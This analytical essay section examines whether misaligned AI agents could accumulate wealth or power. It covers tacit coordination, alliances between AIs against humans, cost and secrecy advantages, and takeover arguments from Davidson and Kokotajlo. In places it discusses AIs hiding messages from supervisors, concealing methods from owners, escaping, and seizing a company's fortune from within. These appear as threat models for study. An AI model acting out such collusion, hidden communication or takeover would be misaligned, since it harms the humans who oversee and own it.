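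The pricing experiments suggest that being identical helps agents coordinate but doesn't guarantee that they will agree on a price or profit from it. In 4 of Lee's 20 runs with four Gemini sellers, all four opened at $3.00 and stayed there. They had agreed on a price without communicating, but it was so high that each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The four GPT sellers, also identical, never agreed on a price. None of these agents had a known shared goal beyond the profit of its own firm, so the experiments provide little evidence about how copies with such a goal would behave.

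### Alliances between AIs with different goals

AIs with different goals might still cooperate against people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay about AIs much more intelligent than humans, gives several reasons to expect this. It responds to the hope that people could stay in control by setting misaligned AIs against each other.

The most abstract reason to expect AIs to act together is that better reasoners become more alike. For a given goal and situation, some decisions are best, so very capable AIs should arrive at similar ways of finding them. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. If it concluded that an alliance was worth joining, it could expect the others to conclude the same, and they might cooperate without discussing it. Humans could not take part, because they don't reason in the same way and couldn't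 verify what the AIs would do.

Trust would be less of a problem if the AIs could build a successor together. They would give it a weighted mixture of their goals, check its design and hand over their resources to it. An AI that wanted paperclips and one that wanted staples would each get a guaranteed share of the proceeds. The essay assumes that the AIs, unlike the humans in this scenario, have worked out how to give a system exactly the goals they choose. The AIs might also hide messages in ordinary text where human supervisors would not notice them.

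The essay's main argument doesn't depend on any of this. Its hypothetical example has two colonial powers that hate each other and a local tribe that tries to play one against the other. The tribe makes one power a reasonable offer, but before they meet again, that power meets its enemy many times, and the enemy can make better offers. The two powers end up dividing the land because they can negotiate with each other faster and in more detail than either can with the tribe.

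This is a plausible account of how two or three powerful AIs might treat people. It applies less well to a thousand agents competing for income, because they form nearly 500,000 pairs, and any agent left out of a deal has a reason to undermine it. One commenter on the essay also expects different alliances, reasoning that misaligned AIs are misaligned with each other too, while AIs that partly share human goals would have a natural reason to side with people.

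Another reply is that coordination takes time and effort no matter how the agents reason. Two agents that know they would gain from working together still have to exchange information, divide up the work and keep their actions in step. Large human organisations struggle with these tasks even when their members want the same thing, which is one reason firms don't grow without limit. On this view, the ability to coordinate will also improve gradually, so power would become concentrated slowly enough for people to notice and respond. Fighting humans for their property would also be wasteful and risky, and AIs might do better by trading with them.

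This reply is partly convincing, because predicting that another agent wants to cooperate doesn't tell you which of fifty data centres it has just rented, or whether it has finished its part of the job. But how much coordination agents need depends heavily on the task. Keeping a price high takes almost none, since each seller only has to leave its own price alone, and fairly weak models have managed that without communicating. Jointly running a business, or hiding one from the authorities, takes much more.

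People are also unlikely to notice in time. Tran and Yu had to copy whole markets to find out whether anyone was enforcing a high price, which nobody can do with a real market. The reply is strongest against a sudden alliance of all AIs, and much weaker against many small arrangements that each raise the members' incomes a little.

If AI agents formed an alliance and shared the gains in proportion to what each contributed, they would all outgrow everyone outside it, including agents that kept competing. A misaligned AI in the alliance would not outgrow its allies.

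### Small individual shares and a large combined one

Even without cooperating, the agents could come to hold most of the world's wealth between them while none of them got ahead of the others. If AI agents together held 1% of all wealth, and their combined holdings outgrew everyone else's by 20% a year, they would hold half of it after about 25 years. A million agents of equal size would then each hold one two-millionth of the world's wealth.

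The agents' total income can rise while each agent's income falls. If a thousand agents earn $1,000 a day each, they earn $1 million a day together. If their number grows to a million and competition cuts each agent's income to $10 a day, the total is $10 million a day. Someone watching for a single agent growing unusually fast would miss this increase.

AI agents' combined share of wealth matters most if they keep their own income and can act together, even briefly. A million agents with half the world's wealth could then use it as a single actor would.

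Competition slows the growth of AI agents' combined share of wealth as long as the customers who benefit from lower prices are people. If the agents colluded, they could keep the money these customers save. But if the customers are also AI agents, lower prices only move money from one agent to another, and competition does nothing to protect the human share.

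## How much more can a more capable agent earn, and for how long?

Cooperation raises the income of a whole group, so an agent that wants to outgrow its peers needs something they lack, most obviously greater ability. Suppose two AI agents sell identical translations, and a job costs the first agent c₁ and the second c₂, where c₁ is lower. The first can win every client by charging just under c₂, a price at which the second would lose money, and keep almost c₂ − c₁ per job.

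If one agent can do a job for $1.50 and its only rival's cost is $2.30, the better agent can charge just under $2.30 and make about 80 cents a job. If both agents become ten times as efficient, their costs fall to 15 and 23 cents, and the better agent makes only about 8 cents. Its profit per job depends on the gap between its costs and its closest rival's, not on how efficient it is. In the first case, a third agent that could also do the job for $1.50 would eliminate the 80-cent profit.

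When sellers commit to quantities instead, the less efficient ones can stay in business, but a cost advantage can still be very profitable. The table shows the earlier Cournot example with one seller making each unit for $10 less than the others.

| Sellers | Profit of the low-cost seller | Profit of each other seller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,600 | $900 |
| 10 | $331 | $67 |
| 100 | $119 | $0.79 |
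| 1,000 | $102 | less than 1 cent |

More rivals reduce everyone's profit, but they reduce the low-cost seller's much less. It earns less than twice as much as its rival when there are two sellers, but about 150 times as much as each of the others when there are a hundred. Having many competitors is therefore poor protection against an agent better than all of them, which is why premise 1 of the argument requires agents of similar ability.

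### What a better bargainer gained

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy or sell. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without human help. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent was Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

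Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku both as a seller and as a buyer. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller instead of Haiku, and for $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. The average price was about $20, so each advantage was roughly an eighth of the price. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

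These figures may be somewhat too high. Models were assigned at random, but the agents chose which deals to make, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have found better opportunities. Most of the goods were also one of a kind, and a buyer who wants a particular bike has to bargain with its owner. A buyer of translations can go to another seller, so bargaining skill probably matters less in the markets where a freelance agent would work.

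The gain also depended on the other agent's model. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers, although these averages cover different items. If everyone upgrades to the stronger model, the advantage should disappear.

People may be slow to upgrade, though, if they notice the difference as little as the employees did. The employees rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, and of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. A misaligned AI that bargained better than its peers might therefore keep its advantage for longer than one that charged visibly lower prices.

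The sums were small. An agent that bought at the Opus discount and resold at the Opus premium would have made about $5 an item, or less than $1,000 even if it had handled all 186 deals in the one market whose trades the employees carried out.

### Races that only the winner profits from

A small lead earns only a small margin when sellers compete on price, but it can win the whole prize in a race. In the earlier example, a hundred equally able agents each spent $10 searching for a $1,000 prize and broke even on average. If one of them were always slightly faster, it would make $990 every time, and the others would lose $10 each until they gave up.

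Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, studied a real contest of this kind among 16 firms that traded 25 large Swedish shares at very high speed between 2010 and 2014. Firms outside the five fastest took in about 10,900 kronor a day on average. Being among the five fastest added about 15,500 kronor, and being the fastest added another 24,600. The fastest firm therefore took in about 51,000 kronor ($6,500) a day, nearly five times as much as those outside the top five.

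A firm's speed rank mattered much more to its revenue than its absolute speed. Once Baron and colleagues took rank into account, a firm's reaction time in microseconds made no clear difference to its revenue. The fastest firms earned more because they reached more of the opportunities first, not because they made more on each krona they traded.

A firm might be both fast and profitable because it is well run, so Baron and colleagues also looked at what happened when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and 2012. Firms that moved up the speed ranking gained more revenue than firms that moved down. There were only seven such changes in rank, and the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

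The leaders' advantage lasted. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was typically 0.63 standard deviations above average in the next. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10 over the five years, yet the industry's revenue did not fall. New firms kept entering, but they were typically slower and earned less, and they were more likely to leave. This suggests that competition does not always remove rents quickly.

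The London study of trading races that Aldridge described, *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021), found similar concentration. Three firms won about 55% of the races, and six firms won 82%. The same three firms also accounted for about two-thirds of the losses, so they entered constantly and often lost. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, small random delays inside the exchange's computers gave the win to a message that had arrived second.

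No firm in either study came close to taking all the profit, and the total available was limited. A typical London race was worth about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, which is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the world's wealth. An agent that won all of them would be rich but would still need other sources of income to get much richer.

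### Trading contests between AI models

Speed is a narrow ability. Several groups have tested whether more general ability pays by letting language models trade.

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the research lab Nof1. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the lab asks whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. In the first season, which ended in November 2025, six models each started with $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*, all six had the same instructions and the season lasted just over two weeks.

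Only the two Chinese models made money in a trading tournament among six AI models. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek. The models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI lost between 42% and 59% of their money, though Protos puts OpenAI's loss at 63%. Together the six lost almost 30%.

The contest was far too short to show which model trades best. Over 16 days, a trader needs a Sharpe ratio above 9 for its profit to be two standard errors above zero, and very few traders come close to that. Each model also competed only once, so one lucky bet could have changed the ranking.

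Other tests give little sign that generally stronger models trade better. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran models for 50 days in live stock and prediction markets. Models with high scores on general tests did not reliably trade better, and success in one market did not carry over to the other. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), one trading system running on GPT-4.1 made 3.8% on a biotechnology share and 41% on Tesla shares. Running on Claude Sonnet 4, it lost 6.9% on the biotechnology share. Such a large difference between the two shares suggests that much of the result was luck.

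*AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a longer test by researchers at Tsinghua University, covering about 27 months of Chinese share prices. The researchers removed company names and other identifying details so that models could not simply remember which shares had risen. Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3%, against 36.9% for the market index, while another model, Kimi, lost 24.2%. The gap is wider than any in Project Deal, but the test used past prices, so no trade could move the market and no rival could respond.

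Running a business is at least as hard. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the research group Andon Labs in which three leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, each started five businesses with $1,000 of capital apiece, a bank account and a way to take payments. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the test mainly shows that the best available models don't yet make easy money when given a bank account.

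So far, there is decent evidence that a lead helps an agent in bargaining and in races, but hardly any that a generally more capable model makes more money as a trader or founder. That could change quickly as models improve.

### How long a lead lasts

The agent with costs of $1.50 keeps its 80 cents a job until a rival's costs fall to the same level. In AI, that can happen within months. OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model that anyone could download. Tom Davidson observes in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) that even the announcement of o1 helped others reproduce it, because it included a graph showing that performance improved with more computing per answer.

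A misaligned AI might have a longer lead if it ran on an unreleased model, because its peers could not rent that model. In July 2025, OpenAI said that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. If delays like these add up, an unreleased model could be most of a year ahead of the best one that anyone can download.

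These are single cases, and leads differ from task to task. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of GPT-5.5 in mid-2026, but GPT-5.5's score would have led the field about nine months earlier. The fastest firms trading Swedish shares kept their lead longer because they improved as fast as their rivals did. An agent that doesn't improve while its peers do would probably lose its advantage in less than a year.

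### Whether a crowded field prevents sudden leads

These leads of a few months might be a poor guide to the future if an AI project makes a sudden leap. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this possibility in a chat room in September 2021, while discussing Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which predicts that the world economy will double within four years before it first doubles within one year.

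Christiano's argument is mostly about investment. If a company can raise some amount of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train a slightly weaker one and earn enormous profits in the meantime. So someone will build the weaker system first. By the time AI is that valuable, anyone trying to pull ahead will be competing with an industry that has spent trillions of dollars on research and has already found the easy improvements.

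Christiano applied this to AlphaGo, which Yudkowsky saw as a clear break from earlier progress. Christiano thought that kind of jump happens when work passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that it should be much rarer once many large laboratories are spending as much as they can.

Yudkowsky replied that a system with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the effect. Before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas had even a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each split atom leads to 0.999 further splits on average, but keeps growing if it leads to 1.001. Yudkowsky thought an AI's ability to improve itself might pass a similar threshold.

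Yudkowsky also doubted that many competitors would be working on the right approach. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, companies were spending heavily on transport, but hardly anyone was investing in the brothers' approach. Somebody might likewise spend $1 billion on the crucial approach to AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Christiano's picture requires many powerful competitors to know which approach will be profitable and act on it. Yudkowsky thought this happened in only a few industries, and that leads persisted even in those. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, for example, was ahead of its rivals even though they were investing billions.

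On the chimpanzee example, Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so a small change could produce a huge, previously unexploited gain. AI companies, by contrast, are looking for such gains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Setting one up could make its sales leap overnight, but only because it had neglected something obvious. According to the essay, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about a third.

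Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the narrower question of income. Christiano's impression was that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a model that earned a great deal, because regulation and slow institutions would get in the way. Yudkowsky instead feared an AI that suddenly became powerful enough not to need customers, and competition for customers would do little to stop such an AI.

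Events since 2021 have given each of them some support. The crowded field that Christiano expected now largely exists. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, while Li and Bye project that AI companies will be earning about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But he also predicted that the chip designer Nvidia would soon lose its large markup as rivals caught up, and that its shares would fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Over the next four years, Nvidia's shares rose far more than those of TSMC, the company he had suggested for comparison.

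In the comments on their discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano also compared forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano settled on 8%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores, each solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability Christiano had, so it favours his view by about two to one, which is weak evidence. Two companies also reached that level at the same contest, as one would expect in a crowded field.

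I think Christiano's argument is the better guide to leads in earning power, because customers pay for gradual improvements and investors can see the profits. It is weaker for abilities that nobody is selling.

### What a lead does to an agent's share

To find out how far a lead of a given length would take an agent, let s be its share of all wealth. The share changes each year by

s × (g − ḡ)

where g is the agent's growth rate and ḡ is the average growth rate of all wealth.

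For a small agent with a constant advantage, the time needed to raise its share from s₀ to s₁ is

ln(s₁/s₀) / (g − ḡ)

A billionth of the world's wealth is very roughly $500,000. Going from there to 1% means multiplying the share by ten million, whose natural logarithm is 16.1. With an advantage of 10 percentage points, this takes about 161 years, and with an advantage of 100 points it takes about 16. (These are continuously compounded rates, so a 100-point advantage multiplies the share by about 2.7 each year.)

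The table shows how much an agent gains if its advantage lasts for a limited time. The last column shows how fast its share would have to double to grow from a billionth to 1% within that time.

| Length of the lead | Effect of a 100-point advantage on the share | Doubling time needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times as large | 4 days |
| 6 months | 1.6 times as large | 8 days |
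| 1 year | 2.7 times as large | 16 days |
| 5 years | 148 times as large | 79 days |

A lead that fades gradually also has a limited effect, even if it never reaches zero. If an advantage starts at 100 points and halves every year, the agent's share levels off at about 4.2 times its starting size.

An agent's wealth can grow extremely fast while it is small. An agent that started with $500,000 and took in as much as the fastest firm trading Swedish shares, about $1.6 million a year, would more than quadruple its money in the first year, before costs. The same income would add less than 0.2% a year to a fortune of $1 billion. To keep doubling its wealth every 16 days, the agent would eventually need to earn trillions of dollars in a few weeks.

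A lead of less than a year therefore looks far too short for a small misaligned AI to gain 1% of the world's wealth through ordinary trade, though it could easily be long enough for the AI to become a millionaire.

### When larger economies grow faster

All this assumes that growth rates don't depend on size. Davidson considers what happens if they do. Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can spend its output on more AI and more robots, which produce more output, which pays for still more of them. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. He illustrates this with the formula

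Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Under this formula, an economy's growth rate is always k times its output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another, and they initially grow at 4% and 2% a year. After 10 years, the first is 2.7 times as large as the second. After 20 years it is 6 times as large, and after 24 years it is 26 times as large. In year 25, the formula makes the first country's output infinite, so some physical limit must slow its growth before then. A country could thus come to dominate the world economy just by starting ahead, without attacking anyone.

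Davidson calls the argument speculative and raises several objections, the first of which concerns trade. If countries trade freely, the relevant size is that of the whole trading group. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own. Davidson thinks a country could reach that share, since Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

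Even a country with more than half of world output would suffer if it stopped trading, because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on specialised suppliers in many countries. Davidson replies that the loss might be brief. If output doubles every year or faster, the country could soon make up for a few bad months, and threatening to stop trading might be enough to get it favourable terms.

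Davidson finds the spread of technology a more serious objection. Other countries can copy what the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Companies in the leading country would compete to sell its technology abroad. They would also have good reason to build things there, because that is where most of the world's factories and workers are. Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

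His argument suggests that a small misaligned AI would have poor prospects, because accelerating growth favours whoever is already largest. An agent with a billionth of the world's wealth that tried to produce everything for itself would, by the formula, grow at about a billionth of the rate of the economy it had left. If it traded with others, it would grow as fast as they did, but its share of total wealth would stay the same. It could match the leaders' technology by copying, but not surpass it. It would still need an advantage over its peers, and it would have less time to use it because their wealth would be growing faster every year.

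### Could one company do it?

A large company would start from a much better position. Davidson considers in an appendix whether such a company could outgrow the rest of the world, and judges it unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by being the first to automate its own research, making rapid progress and using that lead to buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's thinking power, adjusted for quality.

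That would not be enough, because producing things also takes factories, machines and power stations. Davidson puts the world's stock of such physical capital at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. The company would have to build machines that build more machines before a rival caught up with its AI. Suppose it had $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months left. If that capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion by the end of the nine months.

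Davidson estimated that soon after AI could do all human work, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months, and passing $400 trillion would take more than eight and a half years. He later added that the company might have much more capable AI by then, which would make faster doubling more plausible. Governments would also have strong reasons to step in, since so much industrial capacity could have military uses.

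An agent that started with $500,000 would need almost thirty doublings to reach $400 trillion, compared with fewer than nine for the company. To get there in nine months, the agent would have to double its wealth about every nine days.

The company could also keep its technology from spreading more easily than a country could, because it would decide as a single organisation which sales to refuse. A misaligned AI inside such a company could benefit from the company's size without having to build its own wealth from nothing. As long as the owners stayed in control, the wealth would be theirs. But if the AI were running the research, the factories and the accounts, taking control of the company's fortune might be much easier than building one in competition with other AIs.

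## Can secrecy protect an advantage?

Competitors were able to reproduce OpenAI's o1 within months partly because OpenAI had announced it. A misaligned AI that found a better way to make money would have no reason to tell anyone. Premise 2, that the agents can see the same opportunities, would then be false, and rivals couldn't compete away the AI's profit because they wouldn't know about it.

Competitors can learn of a secret edge from the owner's trades or sales, from an insider who changes jobs, or by finding it independently.

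### How others find out

Trades reveal information through prices. In Kyle's model, even a lone informed trader has revealed everything it knows about the share by the close. But the price reveals only the trader's conclusion. If an agent predicts retailers' sales from satellite photographs, its orders may reveal that one retailer's shares are worth $52, but not that it used the photographs, so it can use the same method next quarter.

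Selling a service also reveals little about how the seller produces it. An agent that learned to translate a contract with 50 cents of computing instead of $2 could charge slightly less than its rivals without explaining how. But if it then took half the market, its rivals would realise that a cheaper method existed and have good reason to look for it. An agent that sold the translation software itself would reveal much more, because buyers could reverse-engineer it.

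The risk from insiders grows with the number of people who know the secret. If each of them has a 2% chance per year of taking it to a competitor, a team of five has about a 10% chance of losing it within a year, and a team of 25 has about a 40% chance.

How soon someone else independently discovers an edge depends on how many rivals are looking and how good they are. Suppose one rival would need 100 months on average to find it, and is equally likely to do so on any given day. With ten such rivals searching separately, the first would find it after about ten months on average, and with a thousand, after about three days. If every rival becomes twice as good at searching, these times halve. So keeping an edge perfectly secret may not protect it for long when many capable agents are searching.

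### Three decades of secrecy at Medallion

Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm that trades using mathematical models, is well known for its secrecy. Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge* reports that the firm's Medallion fund returned 66% a year before fees and 39% after them from 1988 to 2021. According to Fortune (2024), the firm's founder, Jim Simons, refused to explain specifically how the fund did this, and competitors tried their best to imitate it while computing power became cheaper.

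Medallion's record is strong evidence that competition does not always eliminate an edge, even over decades, because it is much too long and too good to be luck. Renaissance also shows that a firm can keep a secret among a fairly large staff, since it has about 300 employees, 90 of whom have doctorates in mathematics, physics and similar subjects. But Medallion is very unusual. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) concludes that the fund is a useful counterexample to the belief that markets are efficient, but offers other investors few lessons, if any.

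Medallion has also stayed much smaller than its returns would allow. A fund that started with $20 million in 1988 and reinvested everything at 66% a year would have had hundreds of trillions of dollars by the end of 2021, roughly as much as all the wealth in the world. Renaissance did not let Medallion keep growing, and closed it to outside investors in 2005.

Renaissance's larger funds, which do take outside money, have done less well than Medallion. Medallion gained 25% after fees in 2016, a slow year for the fund, while the other two funds that Morningstar lists gained 21.5% and 10.7%. In April 2020, *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (Whyte, 2020) reported a gap of 17 to 19 percentage points. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor sceptical of Renaissance, called the gap really surprising. It would be less surprising if Medallion's best trades could absorb only a limited amount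 of money. The funds probably use different strategies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fund size, but the same firm with the same researchers could not get Medallion's returns on larger sums.

Other successful firms have limited their size too. The hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw for years returned profits to its clients to keep its funds from growing too large to invest well, according to Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw pauses cash returns despite double-digit gains in 2025* (2026). It has suspended these payments, but its two main funds are still closed to new money.

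The reason, as in Kyle's model, is that a trader's own orders move the price even if nobody else knows what it knows. A misaligned AI with an edge like Medallion's could therefore grow its wealth very quickly at first, but its income would stop growing once it had as much money as the edge could use. When Simons died in 2024, 46 years after he founded the predecessor of Renaissance, he reportedly had more than $31 billion, which is only about 0.006% of the world's wealth.

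### Jane Street's lost profits

When a rival does learn a secret, the damage may be sudden. Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024), from the New York trading firm's lawsuit against the hedge fund manager Millennium, describes a research project that began in 2018. In 2023 the team made costly trades to test a finding that colleagues had doubted. The trades confirmed the finding, and profits multiplied in the second half of the year. Jane Street said it knew of no competitor using a similar strategy, and that outsiders could not have copied the method by watching its trades.

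According to Jane Street, the team worried about leaks as it grew from five people to about twenty-five. One trader, Douglas Schadewald, suggested removing the profits from the firm's internal records because their size might attract attention. Another, Daniel Spottiswood, advised against giving interns any work on the strategy.

Both men left for Millennium in February 2024. Jane Street alleged that they took the strategy with them and that its profits from the strategy fell by more than half in March. It also said that its broker twice paused its orders that month, and that when it asked why, it learned that another firm appeared to be making the same trades.

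The two traders denied the accusation and credited their success to experience rather than secret algorithms, Claims Journal (2024) reports. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), Schadewald said the pair had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April and could not possibly have cost Jane Street more than $150 million. A federal judge refused Jane Street's request for an emergency order, Law360 reported.

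The $4 million is weaker evidence against Jane Street's claim than it seems. In the earlier example based on Kyle's model, a second informed trader cut the first one's profit from nearly $2,000 to about $47 and made only $47 itself. The first trader's loss was about 40 times the second's gain, which is close to the ratio of $150 million to $4 million, about 38. The example shows that a rival can destroy far more profit than it captures, but it doesn't show that Millennium did so. The first trader in the example also lost nearly all its profit, whereas Jane Street said it had lost a little more than half.

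Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street's India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024) reports that, according to lawyers for Millennium and the traders, Jane Street's India options team had record results in the months after the two men left. (An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price.) The reported results are better evidence against Jane Street, but they cover the whole team, so profits from one strategy could still have fallen while others rose. The two sides settled in December 2024 without disclosing the terms, and no court decided whether Millennium had used the strategy or had caused the fall in profits.

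Jane Street also gave away part of its secret by suing to protect it. It had blacked out most details of the strategy in its filings, but a court hearing revealed that the strategy involved options in India and had made $1 billion in 2023. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) explains that press reports about the lawsuit prompted India's market regulator, SEBI, to examine the firm's trading. SEBI calculated that Jane Street had made 365 billion rupees, roughly $4 billion, on the exchange between January 2023 and March 2025. It said that large profits were not a sign of wrongdoing, but it used them to choose which days to examine.

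In July 2025, SEBI accused Jane Street of manipulating an index of bank shares and barred it from trading in India. Jane Street denies this. SEBI lifted the ban after the firm deposited $503 million, but Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the firm had still not resumed trading there. Its appeal was still pending later that month, and a tribunal was considering whether SEBI must hand over more records, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

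### Hoarding discoveries

Medallion and Jane Street kept trading methods secret. An AI project might also keep its discoveries about AI secret and use them to make further discoveries. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could get far ahead of everyone else this way, even if progress was gradual and many projects competed. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world.

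Kokotajlo assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a great power with a thirty-year lead during the industrial era could have conquered the rest of the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At AI's faster pace, he reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

Critics had objected that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to get so far ahead. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project can use every public discovery as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets always has the most discoveries to work with, even if it makes only a small part of the world's progress. Knowing more also helps it discover more, so its lead grows. He estimated at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage under these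 conditions.

The project could lose its secrets through leaks, spying or its own sales. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, because those depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought one company could keep secrets much more easily than a whole economy. The project could also go years without selling anything if investors or a government funded it. DeepMind, for example, was losing roughly a billion dollars a year for its parent company at the time.

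Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had treated a lead counted in ideas as if it were a lead counted in time. The two are related by

lead in years = ideas only the leader has / ideas everyone else finds per year

If the leader has ten exclusive ideas and everyone else finds ten a year, it is a year ahead. If everyone else speeds up to a hundred a year, the same ten ideas put it about five weeks ahead. Even if the leader has doubled its stock to twenty by then, its lead is only about ten weeks, four-fifths shorter than the original year.

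Kokotajlo compared competing projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars along. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

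The model also shows what it would take to preserve a lead. Let s be the share of the leader's new ideas that it finds itself and keeps secret. If this share stays constant for long enough, s is also the share of everything the leader knows that nobody else does, and the others know 1 − s times as much. If knowledge doubles every D months, the others reach the leader's present position after

D × log₂(1 / (1 − s)) months

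| Share of new ideas the leader finds and keeps secret | Lead if knowledge doubles every year | Lead if knowledge doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | half a day | about an hour |
| 10% | 8 weeks | 5 days |
| 30% | 6 months | 16 days |
| 50% | 1 year | 1 month |

These figures assume that the other projects share all their ideas and never rediscover the leader's.

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive and that such leads were reasonably common. He no longer thought that a project producing a small part of the world's progress could easily keep such a lead. But he suggested that if a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough. The table supports his emphasis on a large share of research, but it cannot show that a six-month lead would be decisive.

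Secrecy may also become easier. A commenter pointed out that if research speeds up much more than spying and leaking do, a project can build up more secrets before anyone else learns of them. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough.

The correction implies that a small misaligned AI would have little general lead. An agent responsible for a thousandth of all new ideas would be half a day ahead if knowledge doubled every year. It could still know something valuable about one narrow market, as Jane Street says it did, without being ahead in general. The original argument is more relevant to an AI that controls a leading company from within. Kokotajlo usually imagines AIs first taking over the company that built or bought them, which then gains control of a government through lobbying, activism and some trickery.

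### What an AI can hide

A misaligned AI could keep much of the income that Hanson expected a secretive project to give up. It could sell the results of its method while keeping the method secret, as the translator with the 50-cent process does. It could also use a secret method to trade, which doesn't require customers.

An AI would also be less likely to lose its secret through insiders. Jane Street needed about twenty-five people to run its strategy, and any of them could leave for a rival such as Millennium. An AI agent can instead run twenty-five copies of itself, and a rival could not hire one away with more money. If the copies all pursue the same outcome, none of them gains by selling the secret.

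But the AI's notes and model file must be stored on some computer, and whoever controls that computer may be able to read or copy them. If the AI is still working for its owner, the owner can inspect its trades. An AI that has escaped can't sue anyone who steals its method, though Jane Street's experience suggests that suing may not help much.

The AI would also need outsiders to use its advantage. Jane Street said its broker's remarks helped it detect a competitor, and that a large competitor using the same strategy could not have gone unnoticed. An AI that trades through brokers and exchanges leaves the same traces as a firm, and more of them as it trades more.

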